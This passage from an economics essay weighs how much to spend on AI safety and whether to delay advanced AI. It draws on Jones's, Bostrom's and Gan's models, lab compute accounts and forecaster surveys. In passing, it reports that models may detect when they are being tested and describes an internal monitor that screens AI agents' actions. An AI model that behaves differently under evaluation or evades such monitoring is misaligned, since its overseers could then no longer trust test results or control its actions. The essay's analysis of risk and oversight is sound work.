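That is the total for the whole period. Over ten years, it comes to $100 a year per person, or about $33 billion a year for the United States. This is far less than 1.8% of GDP but more than thirty times what Shulman and Thornley propose.

At a 1% risk, the model supports spending $33 billion a year if the elasticity is constant but nothing on Jones's curve, because the first few billion dollars achieve much more with a constant elasticity. On Jones's curve, $10 billion would lower the risk by only about 0.0001 percentage points, less than a tenth of the reduction needed to break even in Shulman and Thornley's cautious case.

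### What safety money can buy

Jones has no data on how well safety spending works, so he tries almost every possibility. His curve assumes that the hundredth billion dollars reduces risk nearly as much as the first. Returns on real research spending probably fall faster, because funders support the best people and ideas first. If so, the curve understates the benefit of the first few billion dollars, and a modest programme could be worthwhile at a 1% risk even though one costing 1% of GDP would not be.

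It is hard to see how safety research could absorb 1% of US GDP, about $280 billion a year. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, expects to spend $50 billion on computing power for all purposes in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *frontier labs dont use most ai compute*. Skilled researchers are also scarce. Anthropic, which makes Claude, tells investors in its draft prospectus that safety research has unclear returns and competes with model development for limited computing power, money and staff, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*.

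AI may ease the shortage of researchers. In April 2026 Anthropic gave nine Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, which was to close the performance gap between a weak model and a strong one. They closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Two human researchers had closed 23% in a week. But humans chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the findings did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models, as Winsome Marketing notes. Cheap agents help most where a computer can score the answer, and some of the most important safety questions are difficult to score this way. A model may detect that it is being tested, which Anthropic's prospectus calls a "significant limitation" on safety testing.

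Besides research, a company's safety budget has to cover protecting its models from theft, testing new ones for dangerous abilities, and monitoring them in use. A research result can be useless, but a good one, once published, can help every developer at little extra cost. Security, testing and monitoring have more predictable results, but they protect only the systems they cover, and companies have to pay for them again with each new model.

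The amount of oversight also grows as AI is used more. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time in August 2026. A monitor checked every action before it took effect, reviewing more than a billion decisions that month and blocking about one in 47,000. A separate system flagged some 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, which passed about 50 to humans. Oversight like this can absorb a lot of money without any new ideas. A budget near 1% of GDP would have to go mostly to this kind of work, and Jones's single curve doesn't distinguish it from research.

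### What AI companies spend now

Reliable figures are scarce even for individual companies. Anthropic's prospectus gives no total for safety research. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi thinks the public version plays down the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety.

In September 2026, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* and began reporting how it divides its computing power. In one week of July, about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development went to safety, Mint reports. Anthropic calls its estimates conservative and notes that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on computing power, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

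A rough dollar figure follows from the company's accounts. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that training, research and internal use took at least $5.93 billion of computing power in the first half of 2026. If the July share held throughout, safety received:

6% × $5.93 billion ≈ $360 million

That is about $700 million a year before salaries, or about 0.0025% of US GDP. The estimate is rough because it extrapolates from a single week and because the $5.93 billion includes some internal use that isn't research. Even so, one company's spending on computing for safety is now of the same order as the $1 billion a year that Shulman and Thornley wanted the US government to spend on AI.

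Publications give another rough measure of how much safety work AI companies do. A post on the forum LessWrong, *how much of ai labs research is safety*, found a steady fall in safety's share of Anthropic's published research. The count, described in *safety blogs*, covers 86 Anthropic posts from 2021 to 2025, which a language model classified based on their titles. The LessWrong post acknowledges that the amount of safety work may not have fallen, since Anthropic may have started publishing more about its products.

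### Whose computing power should safety research take?

Safety researchers use the same chips that labs need to build stronger models and serve customers, so a larger share for safety has to come from one or the other. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models that choice for a single lab during an 18-month "takeoff", in which AI goes from automating programming to outperforming the best human experts.

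The lab starts with 50% of its computing power in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers, and the total doubles every six months. The danger of losing control of AI rises as the models become more capable. Part of it builds up with every month spent at a given level and part with every step forward. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, and the lab's danger at any moment is:

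(danger per month + danger per step × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

Knowledge gained early is worth more because it reduces all later danger. Half of the learning in the model happens without dedicated computing power, for instance from studying AI systems already in use. The other half has diminishing returns, so raising the share of computing power devoted to safety from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

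Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe if nothing changes, a figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and also tries 25%. A regulator then tries to lower the chance of catastrophe, but customers can lose at most 11.5% of the services they would have had during the takeoff, and no advance can arrive more than a year late.

If the lab devotes 14.8% of its computing power to safety research throughout, taking all of the increase from what serves customers, the chance of catastrophe falls to 57.7%. Diverting the same amount of computing power from customers reduces the chance further if it is done early. If the lab starts with more than a third of its computing power in safety research and lowers that share in steps, returning to 5% at about month 15, when AI has made half of its progress, the chance falls to 51.0%. If the chance of catastrophe is 25% to begin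 with, the early approach lowers it to 13.8%.

Taking the computing power from capability research also slows progress, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up. At the 14.8% safety share, each unit taken this way reduces the danger 25% more than a unit taken from customers. But customers then wait longer for better models and for the chips that the lab will free up when capability research ends. If customers could use nearly all of those chips at once, Gan finds it better to take computing power from customers now. If they could use none of them, the lab should take some from capability research too.

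If capability research already takes more than 64% of the lab's total, it becomes the cheaper source for extra safety work in either case. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73% of its spending on computing power in the first half of 2026 did not go to serving paying customers, so Gan concludes that extra safety work there should come from slowing capability research. But the 73% includes free users and the company's own use of Claude, and Gan concedes that the research share could be below 64%.

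All of this depends on how productive safety research is, which Gan doesn't measure. He sets it by assuming that a one-year pause at the start would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. Under that assumption, raising the safety share from 5% to 14.5% lowers the risk by about 17 percentage points. If safety research is only a quarter as productive, the same increase lowers the risk by only about one point, from 97.9% to 96.8%.

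Gan's model contains no prices, but Anthropic's accounts allow a rough conversion to dollars. The company's bill for computing power was $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, and 14.8% of that is about $1.3 billion, or $2.6 billion a year. This is nearly four times what Anthropic seems to spend on computing power for safety now, and about 0.01% of US GDP.

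## How much economic growth is it worth giving up to slow a risky technology?

Slowing a technology can cost far more than a safety budget. If an AI that raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year arrives a year late, incomes in every later year are about 8% lower than without the delay. If the AI would also have cured diseases, some people die during the delay whom it could have saved. Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that 170,000 people die every day. That is about 62 million a year, though nobody knows how many of those deaths AI could prevent.

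### The risk people would accept for faster growth

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023; published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024) calculated how large a risk of killing everyone a society should accept from a hypothetical AI that raises growth to 10% a year. The answer depends mainly on how much people gain from extra consumption when they are already well off.

Jones describes this with a utility function, which gives the value to a person of living for a year at consumption c:

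u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) ÷ (1−γ)

Here c is consumption as a multiple of today's US average, and death has a utility of zero. The constant ū makes life better than death. Jones sets it so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption, since Americans value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000. γ (gamma) measures risk aversion, or how quickly extra consumption loses value as consumption rises.

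When γ is 1, the function becomes u = 6 + log c, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to utility, about 0.7. When γ is 2, it becomes u = 7 − 1/c. The first doubling then adds 0.5, the next adds only 0.25, and utility can never exceed 7. In later slides, Jones remarks that we need more years to enjoy what we have rather than a fourth flat-screen TV.

His first model assumes a 1% chance of extinction for every year the AI runs. Society should keep it running until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, because ten is the ratio of the growth rate to the yearly risk. With logarithmic utility, the value of life rises so slowly from six to ten that society runs the AI for 40 years, accepting a 33% chance of extinction to become 55 times richer if it survives. With γ at 2, society stops after 4.5 years, accepting a 4% risk to become 57% richer. If the yearly risk is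 2%, the ratio is only five, and society should switch the AI off immediately even with logarithmic utility.

In the second model, everyone faces the whole risk at once, and the alternative is ordinary growth of 2%. Jones adds up utility over all future years, marking it down by 1% a year for time and another 1% for deaths. With γ at 2:

without AI: 7 ÷ 0.02 − 1 ÷ (0.02 + 0.02) = 325

with AI: 7 ÷ 0.02 − 1 ÷ (0.02 + 0.10) ≈ 341.7

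highest acceptable risk: 1 − 325 ÷ 341.7 ≈ 4.9%

Growing five times as fast makes the future only about 5% better, so a risk above about 5% is too high. If the AI also halves the death rate, from 1% to 0.5% a year, the 0.02 in the second line becomes 0.015, which raises the total to 458 and the acceptable risk to 29%.

| What a successful AI brings | Near-logarithmic (γ = 1.01) | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
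| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

Jones's slides give the cutoff for 10% growth as "2% or less" when γ is 2 or 3, but in the paper it is that low only when γ is 3. Longer lives raise the cutoff so much because the benefit of living longer isn't limited by the ceiling on utility. Only a person's total risk of death matters in this model, whether it comes from cancer or AI.

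Jones admits that many people would reject that last assumption, which treats a 10% chance of human extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. They would accept less risk than the table shows. Giving more weight to the distant future also lowers the cutoff if AI brings only wealth, because there is more to lose. If AI also halves the death rate, giving the future more weight raises the cutoff, to above 90% in one of Jones's examples, because future people would live longer too.

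### What a year's delay has to achieve

Jones compares using AI with never using it. Most governments would also have the milder option of waiting while safety research lowers the risk. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) added pauses to Jones's model. A correction in August 2025 reported that the original code had missed the best answer in some cases where a pause was worthwhile.

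Bostrom's model of waiting counts years of life instead of consumption, and only for people now alive. They have about 40 years left on average. He supposes that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If the choice is between launching now and never, launching raises life expectancy whenever:

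(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40

That holds for any risk below 97%. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

The same two models also apply to a one-year delay, which is a much smaller sacrifice. Suppose that launching now carries a 2% risk of extinction. The second column shows the smallest reduction in that risk that would justify waiting a year.

| What a successful AI brings | Cut in risk needed to justify a one-year delay |
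|---|---|
| 10% growth, γ = 2 | 0.16 points |
| Infinite consumption at once, γ = 2 | 0.25 points |
| 10% growth and half the death rate, γ = 2 | 0.62 points |
| 10% growth, logarithmic utility | 0.70 points |
| Life expectancy of 1,400 years, actual death rate while waiting | 0.69 points |
| Life expectancy of 1,400 years, Bostrom's death rate while waiting | more than 2 points |

For the first row, launching now is worth 98% of 341.7, or 334.8. Waiting gives a safe year worth 5.95, then an AI future worth 335.1 if all goes well. The two options have equal value if the later launch carries a 1.84% risk.

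Suppose a year's delay would lower the risk from 2% to 1.5%. With γ at 2, the delay is worthwhile if AI brings only wealth, even infinite wealth, but not if it also halves the death rate. The difference between 10% growth and infinite consumption in this case is less than a tenth of a point. With logarithmic utility, growth alone is enough to make the delay not worthwhile. The decision therefore depends on how quickly extra wealth loses its value and how many deaths AI would prevent.

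In the last row, even eliminating the risk entirely wouldn't justify a one-year delay. Bostrom gives everyone a constant one-in-forty chance of dying each year. That fits a remaining life expectancy of 40 years, but in a world of 8 billion people it means 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the number he cites. Most people with 40 years left have a lower chance than that of dying next year. With the actual number of deaths, the delay is justified if it cuts the risk by about 0.7 percentage points, so Bostrom's constant rate makes short delays look much harder to justify than they are.

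The needed cut in risk is smaller when the starting risk is high, because fewer people would have lived to enjoy the benefits anyway. At a starting risk of 75%, a cut of 0.6 percentage points is enough even with Bostrom's death rate. He cites a general rule from Binder (2021) that waiting is worthwhile only while safety improves faster than people die. If one in forty people die each year, another year of waiting must raise the chance of a successful launch by more than 2.5% of its current value.

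### Whether going slower is safer

So far, waiting has been assumed to be safe, except that people die of ordinary causes in the meantime. Economists disagree about whether slower progress reduces existential risk, largely because they assume different kinds of risk.

In a 2023 paper on regulating transformative technologies, which Jones summarizes, Acemoglu and Lensman find that a society still learning how harmful a technology is may do best to delay adopting it if some of the harm is irreversible. If people can withdraw a bad technology, they can try it early and learn how harmful it is with little lasting harm. Otherwise, early adoption may cause permanent harm that another year of evidence would have prevented.

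Leopold Aschenbrenner reached a different result in 2020. In his model, humanity is in a "time of perils", advanced enough to build weapons that could wipe it out but not rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Richer societies are willing to spend more on safety. Faster growth may therefore raise the danger for a while but improve the odds of long-run survival, because it ends the perilous period sooner, as Bostrom explains.

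In a 2026 paper, Philip Trammell and Aschenbrenner distinguish risk that builds up with time from risk that builds up with progress, which explains much of the disagreement. Suppose a dangerous stretch of development takes ten years, with a 1% chance of catastrophe each year. The total risk is about 10%, and going at half speed raises it to 18%. If the stretch instead consists of ten advances that each carry a 1% risk, the total is about 10% at any speed. In both cases, slowing down helps only if people use the extra time to make the later years or advances safer.

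Growth can also bring protection, as in Aschenbrenner's model, but this seems a weak reason to hurry AI. Countries can already afford the measures Shulman and Thornley propose. The case for speed is stronger when a danger persists until a new technology removes it. For example, a vaccine that arrives two years early shortens the exposure by two years.

### Whether to pause early or late

If safety research improves as AI does, a pause near the end of development might achieve more than one at the start. Bostrom expects a burst of safety progress once researchers can study the finished system instead of its weaker predecessors. In his model, this progress is very rapid for weeks or months, fast for about another year, and slower after that. He concludes that in many cases the best plan, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to develop the system quickly and then delay its release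 by a few months or years.

The best delay he finds is short when the starting risk is low. It is longest when safety research is moderately productive. If research is very productive, most of the work is soon done, and if it is very unproductive, waiting achieves little. A 3% discount rate lengthens the best delay by reducing the value of distant centuries of life. Slower ageing would also lengthen it, because people could wait longer. If a medical breakthrough slowed ageing by 90% without superintelligence, waiting 50 years could make sense. Using safety tests can work better than setting a fixed date, because a developer can release a system that keeps passing and hold back one that keeps failing, as long as somebody is willing to act on the results.

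Bostrom accepts that people's interests conflict, because the old and sick gain more from an early launch than the young and healthy, who have more time to wait. Jones finds a similar division by income, because poor people gain more from growth than rich people do.

In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the acceleration he sees in Bostrom's paper abhorrent in present circumstances. The online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* advises readers not to fixate on the numbers, and says that choosing the best date all things considered would require weighing factors it leaves out. Future generations are the largest of these.

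The plan to pause late also depends on keeping a finished system safely contained. In Bostrom's model, the catastrophe happens at launch. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) instead assumes that the danger comes from training and running advanced AI models, whether or not they are released. In its takeoff scenario, taken from Gan's earlier paper, three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. The first AI model in the takeoff is much safer than later ones, so a pause at the start builds up safety knowledge at very little risk. Gan allows that later research may be more productive, but a late pause can't undo the risk already taken.

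Gan asks whether a regulator can promise both a limit on monthly danger and a limit on delay. His limit on danger is close to one that the AI Futures Project proposed, and comes to about 1.6% a month for each of three companies. No milestone may arrive more than a year late, because a rival country might then catch up. He works out the time required as follows:

- Without any safety knowledge, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous, so research has to halve the danger 5.8 times.
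- With all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, or about 17 months in total.
- The regulator has 30 months, made up of the 18-month takeoff and the year of delay.

Seventeen months is well within thirty. But the 2.9-month figure depends on the same assumption as Gan's earlier paper, that a one-year pause would lower the risk from 75% to 40%. If the research is less than 57% as productive as this assumes, no rule can meet both guarantees. Gan's schedule meets them only if the research is at least 69% as productive.

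On that schedule, the lab spends a year only on safety. Its computing power quadruples that year, so it can then follow the original development path a year late with 12.5% of its chips instead of 50%, and use the rest for safety research. At 69% productivity, the chance of catastrophe is 8%. Customers get no service for all 30 months and lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. If research is as productive as Gan assumes, seven and a half months of learning is enough to keep both promises, and the loss is 4.1%.

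Gan counts only the lost AI services, not slower growth elsewhere or deaths that better medicine would have prevented. He also assumes that computing power grows at the same rate during the pause, although investors might buy fewer chips if labs couldn't earn money from them. Still, a year that lowers the risk from 75% to 40% would be worth the loss under every assumption in the table of one-year delays. If the research were only a quarter as productive and the starting risk were the same, Gan's formula for the pause would give a final risk of 67%, and that eight-point cut would still be far more than enough to justify the delay.

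### The cost of waiting until 2040

A longer delay means giving up more growth. RAND's *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* compares an economy that embraces autonomous AI agents with one that limits AI to tools. In its simulations, the agent economy grows an average of 3.8 percentage points faster per year between 2025 and 2045 and ends up nearly four times as large. A steady 3.8-point advantage would make it only about twice as large, so a few simulations with enormous growth probably pull up the average. RAND assumes that the agents are safe. If the tool economy grew at 2%, Jones's model with γ at 2 would justify giving up agents permanently only if their extinction risk were above 3.6%.

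The most detailed proposal for a long but temporary delay is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in 2026. In its scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race towards superintelligence, which would otherwise arrive in 2030. Governments make AI research public so that they can check one another's work, and companies in several countries advance slowly together until 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, told Semafor that they are "not exactly de-growthers".

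The economy in the scenario grows very fast even with the delay. According to Rodriguez and Cox, in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, GDP grows by about 85% a year by 2032–33, and governments limit growth to one doubling a year by capping and trading computing power. AI development pauses in the mid-2030s, with AI that outperforms top human experts. By 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs, and a dividend from the proceeds supports everyone. According to a footnote in the scenario, quoted by a reader on the AI Futures Project's blog, world GDP grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, an average of 70% a year, and would grow more without the limits.

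Suppose that unrestricted superintelligence would have made everyone infinitely rich in 2030, which is the worst case for the delay. With γ at 2, utility would then be 7 from the start. Under the plan, it is 6 at first and, if consumption keeps pace with GDP, 6.995 after ten years. The decade's total shortfall is about 1.9, out of a total future utility of 350. On these assumptions, cutting extinction risk by about half a percentage point would make up for the lost wealth. With logarithmic utility, infinite wealth would be worth almost any risk, and the loss from the delay would have no upper limit.

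The delay would do much more harm by holding back medical progress. At the present rate, about 620 million people, or 8% of the world's population, would die in those ten years. The thresholds below assume that superintelligence could have saved all of them and extended everyone's life expectancy to 1,400 years, and that AI at the level of human experts would save nobody. Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo puts the chance of catastrophe under the plan at about 15%. If that is right and the deal holds, the ten-year delay raises life expectancy only if the risk at full speed is above about 21%. With Bostrom's higher death rate, the threshold is 33%.

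The AI Futures Project's worked example uses a 75% risk at full speed, which exceeds both thresholds. Gan also cites a group of forecasters who put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, which exceeds only the lower one. The median estimates of 5–10% in surveys of AI researchers are below both. To justify a delay, people who accept those estimates would need to make it shorter or give some weight to future generations. But the threshold falls if the AI available during the delay can cure diseases, which seems likely if it outperforms top human experts.

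The growth figures are also in doubt. *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates that a fully automated economy could double in about a year with current production methods, or about two years with moderate saving, so the scenario is close to the upper limit of that estimate. Pethokoukis (2026), in *Superintelligence soon*, finds its economic argument weak even for readers who accept the technological one. If growth is much slower both with and without the deal, the citizens' dividend would be smaller, but people would also lose less by waiting.

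## When does cost-benefit analysis stop being a reliable guide?

Cost-benefit analysis values a safety programme or a year's delay mostly by multiplying a probability by the value of what would be lost. Economists and philosophers have found several situations in which this gives a wrong or meaningless answer. Most of them matter a great deal for very costly measures and much less for cheap ones.

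### A price taken from small risks

The value of a statistical life is based on how much people pay to avoid risks of death of around 1 in 10,000. Applying it to a large risk can produce a figure higher than many people could pay. At $10 million a life, removing a 50% risk of death would be worth $5 million to each person, whatever their income.

Jones's utility function shows where cost-benefit analysis goes wrong. When γ is 2, a year of life is worth six years of consumption. Each amount in the table is a permanent share of income, calculated on the assumption that incomes would otherwise stay flat.

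| Risk of death | Standard method | Most a person would pay to remove it | Rise in income needed to accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 6% | 5.7% | 6.5% |
| 10% | 60% | 37.5% | 200% |
| 50% | 300% | 75% | no amount is enough |

The last column matters for AI because companies are creating a new risk. Asking what people would pay to remove the risk assumes that they have to buy their safety, while asking what they would accept to bear it assumes that they already have a right to be safe. The two amounts are nearly equal at a 1% risk but far apart at 10%, and above about 14% no amount of wealth is enough compensation.

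People who buy smoke alarms expect the world to carry on if they die. They might pay more to prevent a catastrophe that would also kill their children, their friends and everyone else than to avoid an equal risk to themselves alone. Economists are wary of adding what people would pay for others' safety to the total. Someone who cares about her neighbour's overall welfare cares about his money as well as his safety, and he would have to help pay for the measure that protects him. But this objection doesn't apply to concern for people not yet born, who won't share the bill.

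For programmes of the size Shulman and Thornley propose, the standard value of a statistical life is about right or too low. Their package lowers each American's risk of death by about 1 in 18,000 a year, which is close to the risks economists study. Cost-benefit analysis becomes unreliable for measures that remove or impose a risk of several percent.

### Losses without a limit

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, described a more basic failure of cost-benefit analysis. When a probability distribution has "fat tails", extreme outcomes are rare, but their probability falls only slowly as they get worse. Weitzman argued that damage from climate change has this kind of distribution because scientists have so little evidence about the extremes. He gave very rough estimates of a 5% chance that eventual warming exceeds 10°C and a 1%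 chance that it exceeds 20°C.

Under Martin Weitzman's "dismal theorem", the expected loss can be infinite if the tail is fat enough. Each worse outcome is less likely, but the harm can grow faster than the probability shrinks. An analyst can get a finite answer only by setting a limit on how bad things can become, and the answer then depends on that limit.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that a disaster cuts everyone's consumption to a half or less, a 0.5% chance that it cuts it to a quarter or less, and so on, halving each time. The table shows what share of income people should give up to eliminate the risk, depending on how low consumption could fall.

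| Lowest possible consumption | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 of today's | 1.0% | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| 1/32 | 1.3% | 4.8% | 28% |
| about 1/1,000 | 1.4% | 9.1% | 82% |
| about 1/1,000,000 | 1.4% | 17% | 99.4% |

When γ is 3, the result depends almost entirely on the chosen consumption floor. We have no evidence about life on a thousandth of today's consumption, which in practice nobody would survive.

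Nordhaus (2011) replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* that the theorem holds only under special conditions: the tail must be fat enough relative to people's aversion to risk, and utility must fall without limit as consumption approaches zero. When γ is 1, the floor in the example hardly matters. People also run tiny risks of disaster every day without paying everything they have to avoid them. In his own model of climate and the economy, a catastrophe required a combination of a very sensitive climate, very steep damages, and governments that failed to react as the evidence came in. That last condition is less reassuring for AI if, as Bostrom argues, there is no second attempt after an existential catastrophe.

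Standard cost-benefit analysis caps the cost of extinction because it counts each death only as the value of a statistical life. At $7 million per life, the deaths of all Americans would cost $2.3 quadrillion. The cap depends on the value chosen for a life, and Posner's figure of $50,000 would make it 140 times smaller.

### Several catastrophes at once

*Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) notes that most economic models still treat hazards independently. Martin and Pindyck (2015) showed in *Averting Catastrophes* that doing so can lead a government to overspend even if each calculation is correct.

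Suppose a country faces five possible catastrophes. It would give up 20% of its income for good to avert any one of them, and averting each costs 15%. All five measures pass a cost-benefit test. But the country would not give up five times 20%, which is everything it has, to be rid of all five. With γ at 2, averting n of them is as good as multiplying income by 1 + 0.25n, while paying for them multiplies income by 0.85^n:

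| Catastrophes averted | Share of income spent | Net effect, as a permanent change in income |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | +6.3% |
| 2 | 28% | +8.4% |
| 3 | 39% | +7.5% |
| 4 | 48% | +4.4% |
| 5 | 56% | −0.2% |

The best choice is to avert two of the five catastrophes and accept the risk of the other three. Averting all five is slightly worse than doing nothing, because each payment leaves the country poorer and makes the next one a greater sacrifice.

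The effect almost disappears when the costs are small. Shulman and Thornley's package costs about 0.14% of US GDP a year, so a government could add several programmes like it without worrying about their order. It couldn't do that with Jones's proposals to spend 8–16% of GDP on AI safety. A country considering sacrifices that large has to compare whole combinations of measures, as Wiens said about reforms that compete for political goodwill.

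### Probabilities that nobody can check

All of these calculations take the probability of catastrophe as given. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments shouldn't use such estimates to set AI policy. Astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids hit Earth by counting small impacts and applying physics. Forecasters have no comparable past cases or reliable theory for human extinction caused by AI, so their estimates are what Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

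*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay republished under that title in 2026, argues that a forecaster's record on elections and wars is little help in judging their estimates of AI risk, because it can't reveal a habit of exaggerating very rare events. The essay compares a forecaster who always knows the true probability with one who is just as good but never gives less than 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show that the first is better. The essay also suggests that people who already worry about AI may be more likely to take up forecasting, and points out that many AI researchers chose their field because they believe AI can change the world. It argues that governments owe the public a justification before restricting what people may do, and that a guess doesn't provide one. The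 2026 version adds that newer estimates are no more rigorous than the earlier ones.

The estimates disagree. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament, the XPT, for experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of short-range prediction. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. In a smaller follow-up, reported in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the institute brought together people chosen because they disagreed strongly. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

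The institute asked again in spring 2026, this time about AI killing more than 10% of the world's population, a much lower bar than 5 billion deaths. The new medians come from Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article:

| AI kills more than 10% of people | Experts, 2022 | Superforecasters, 2022 | Experts, 2026 | Superforecasters, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.35% | 0.01% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
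| By 2050 | 5% | 0.73% | 2% | 0.88% |
| By 2100 | 12% | 2.13% | 5% | 2.4% |

On this question, the gap between experts' and superforecasters' estimates for 2100 has narrowed from nearly sixfold to about twofold. Most of the change is in the experts' estimates, but the 2026 survey used a different panel, so this doesn't show that individual experts changed their minds. The superforecasters' estimate for 2030 is ten times higher than before, even though less time remains.

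Narayanan and Kapoor would trust the superforecasters over the AI experts if they had to choose. But Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. This matters because estimates of the danger depend on how fast AI progresses. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Superforecasters gave a higher chance than experts (70% versus 62%) that AI will cause a smaller disaster, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, by 2050.

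Asking AI systems hasn't settled the matter. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models a question from a survey of AI researchers. The models were presumably trained on many human estimates, so their 10% answer is weak independent evidence. Harford (2026) reports in *The problem with P(doom)*, however, that the institute's own panel of AI forecasters puts the chance of AI killing around a billion people by 2050 at less than 5%.

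Forecasters who give low estimates of the risk may also be assuming that governments will act. Experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the EU will restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. A government that cited their low estimates as a reason to do nothing might make the risk higher than they estimated.

### Whether the case survives low estimates

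Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that governments also have to plan for nuclear escalation, which has almost no past cases to count. She works for Metaculus, a forecasting website, and thinks policymakers should ask what level of risk is unacceptable instead of worrying about the details of each forecast. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) similarly asks how high a probability of doom a benevolent planner would tolerate in return for faster growth. If every credible estimate is on the same side of such a threshold, the government doesn't need to know which one is right.

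The superforecasters' numbers provide a demanding test. A forum post, *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?*, did the calculation with the 2022 figures. Its author had not checked the workings, but the method is simple enough to repeat with the 2026 figure of 0.88% by 2050. Suppose that the catastrophe kills only a tenth of the population, the smallest toll that counts:

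0.88% × 10% × 370 million Americans ≈ 326,000 expected deaths

1% of those deaths × $7 million ≈ $23 billion

$23 billion ÷ 1.03^24 ≈ $11 billion

A $10 billion research programme would therefore pay for itself if it removed about 1% of the risk, or a little over 2% at a 7% discount rate. The benefits of Shulman and Thornley's AI proposal still easily exceed its cost under the low estimates, provided that the research has some effect.

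Costlier measures fail the cost-benefit test. With the full cost counted, Jones's baseline supports large budgets only if the extinction risk over ten years is above about 2.4%, far more than superforecasters believe. Delaying advanced AI also fails the test for most purposes. If launching it carries the superforecasters' 0.38% risk of extinction and would bring only faster growth, a one-year delay must remove about half of that risk to be worthwhile, with γ at 2. If the AI would also halve the death rate, even removing all of the risk wouldn't justify a one-year delay.

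Unreliable probabilities therefore matter most for the policies that worry Narayanan and Kapoor, such as restrictions on AI development. They want governments to choose measures that suit a wide range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. A reader of their essay replied that such measures should also be good enough if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that restricting AI would probably increase existential risk. That claim is itself a forecast about an unprecedented event, and Hickman asks how large the increase would be.

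### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

Thresholds are no help if the loss is so large that any probability exceeds them. In a 2013 paper, Bostrom considered an estimate that the future could hold 10^52 human lives and gave it only a 1% chance of being right. He then supposed that someone lowers existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point:

10^52 × 1% × 10^−20 = 10^30 expected lives

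Almost any other use of money looks trivial by comparison, even saving a billion people for certain. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal reward makes it rational to believe in God.

Thorstad (2023), in *High Risk, Low Reward*, attacks the assumption that a saved humanity would last that long. Suppose each century is worth v if humanity survives it, and that the chance of extinction is r in every century. Surviving this century is then worth v ÷ r, counting the later centuries it makes possible. If r is 20%, that is only five centuries' worth. Lowering this century's risk by 0.1 percentage points gains:

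0.001 × v ÷ 0.2 = 0.005v

That is half a year's worth of human life. With a continuing risk of 0.1% a century, the same cut would gain a whole century's worth. Even removing all of this century's risk gains only v, whatever r is. People who think humanity is in great danger therefore have less reason to expect enormous benefits from prevention, unless they also think the danger will soon pass.

The estimated cost-effectiveness of Matheny's asteroid system depends heavily on how long humanity is expected to survive. Matheny estimated a cost of $2.50 per life-year, assuming that humanity would last another 1.6 million years. If the risk of extinction were 20% in every century, humanity would last about 500 years on average, and the cost would be $8,000 per life-year.

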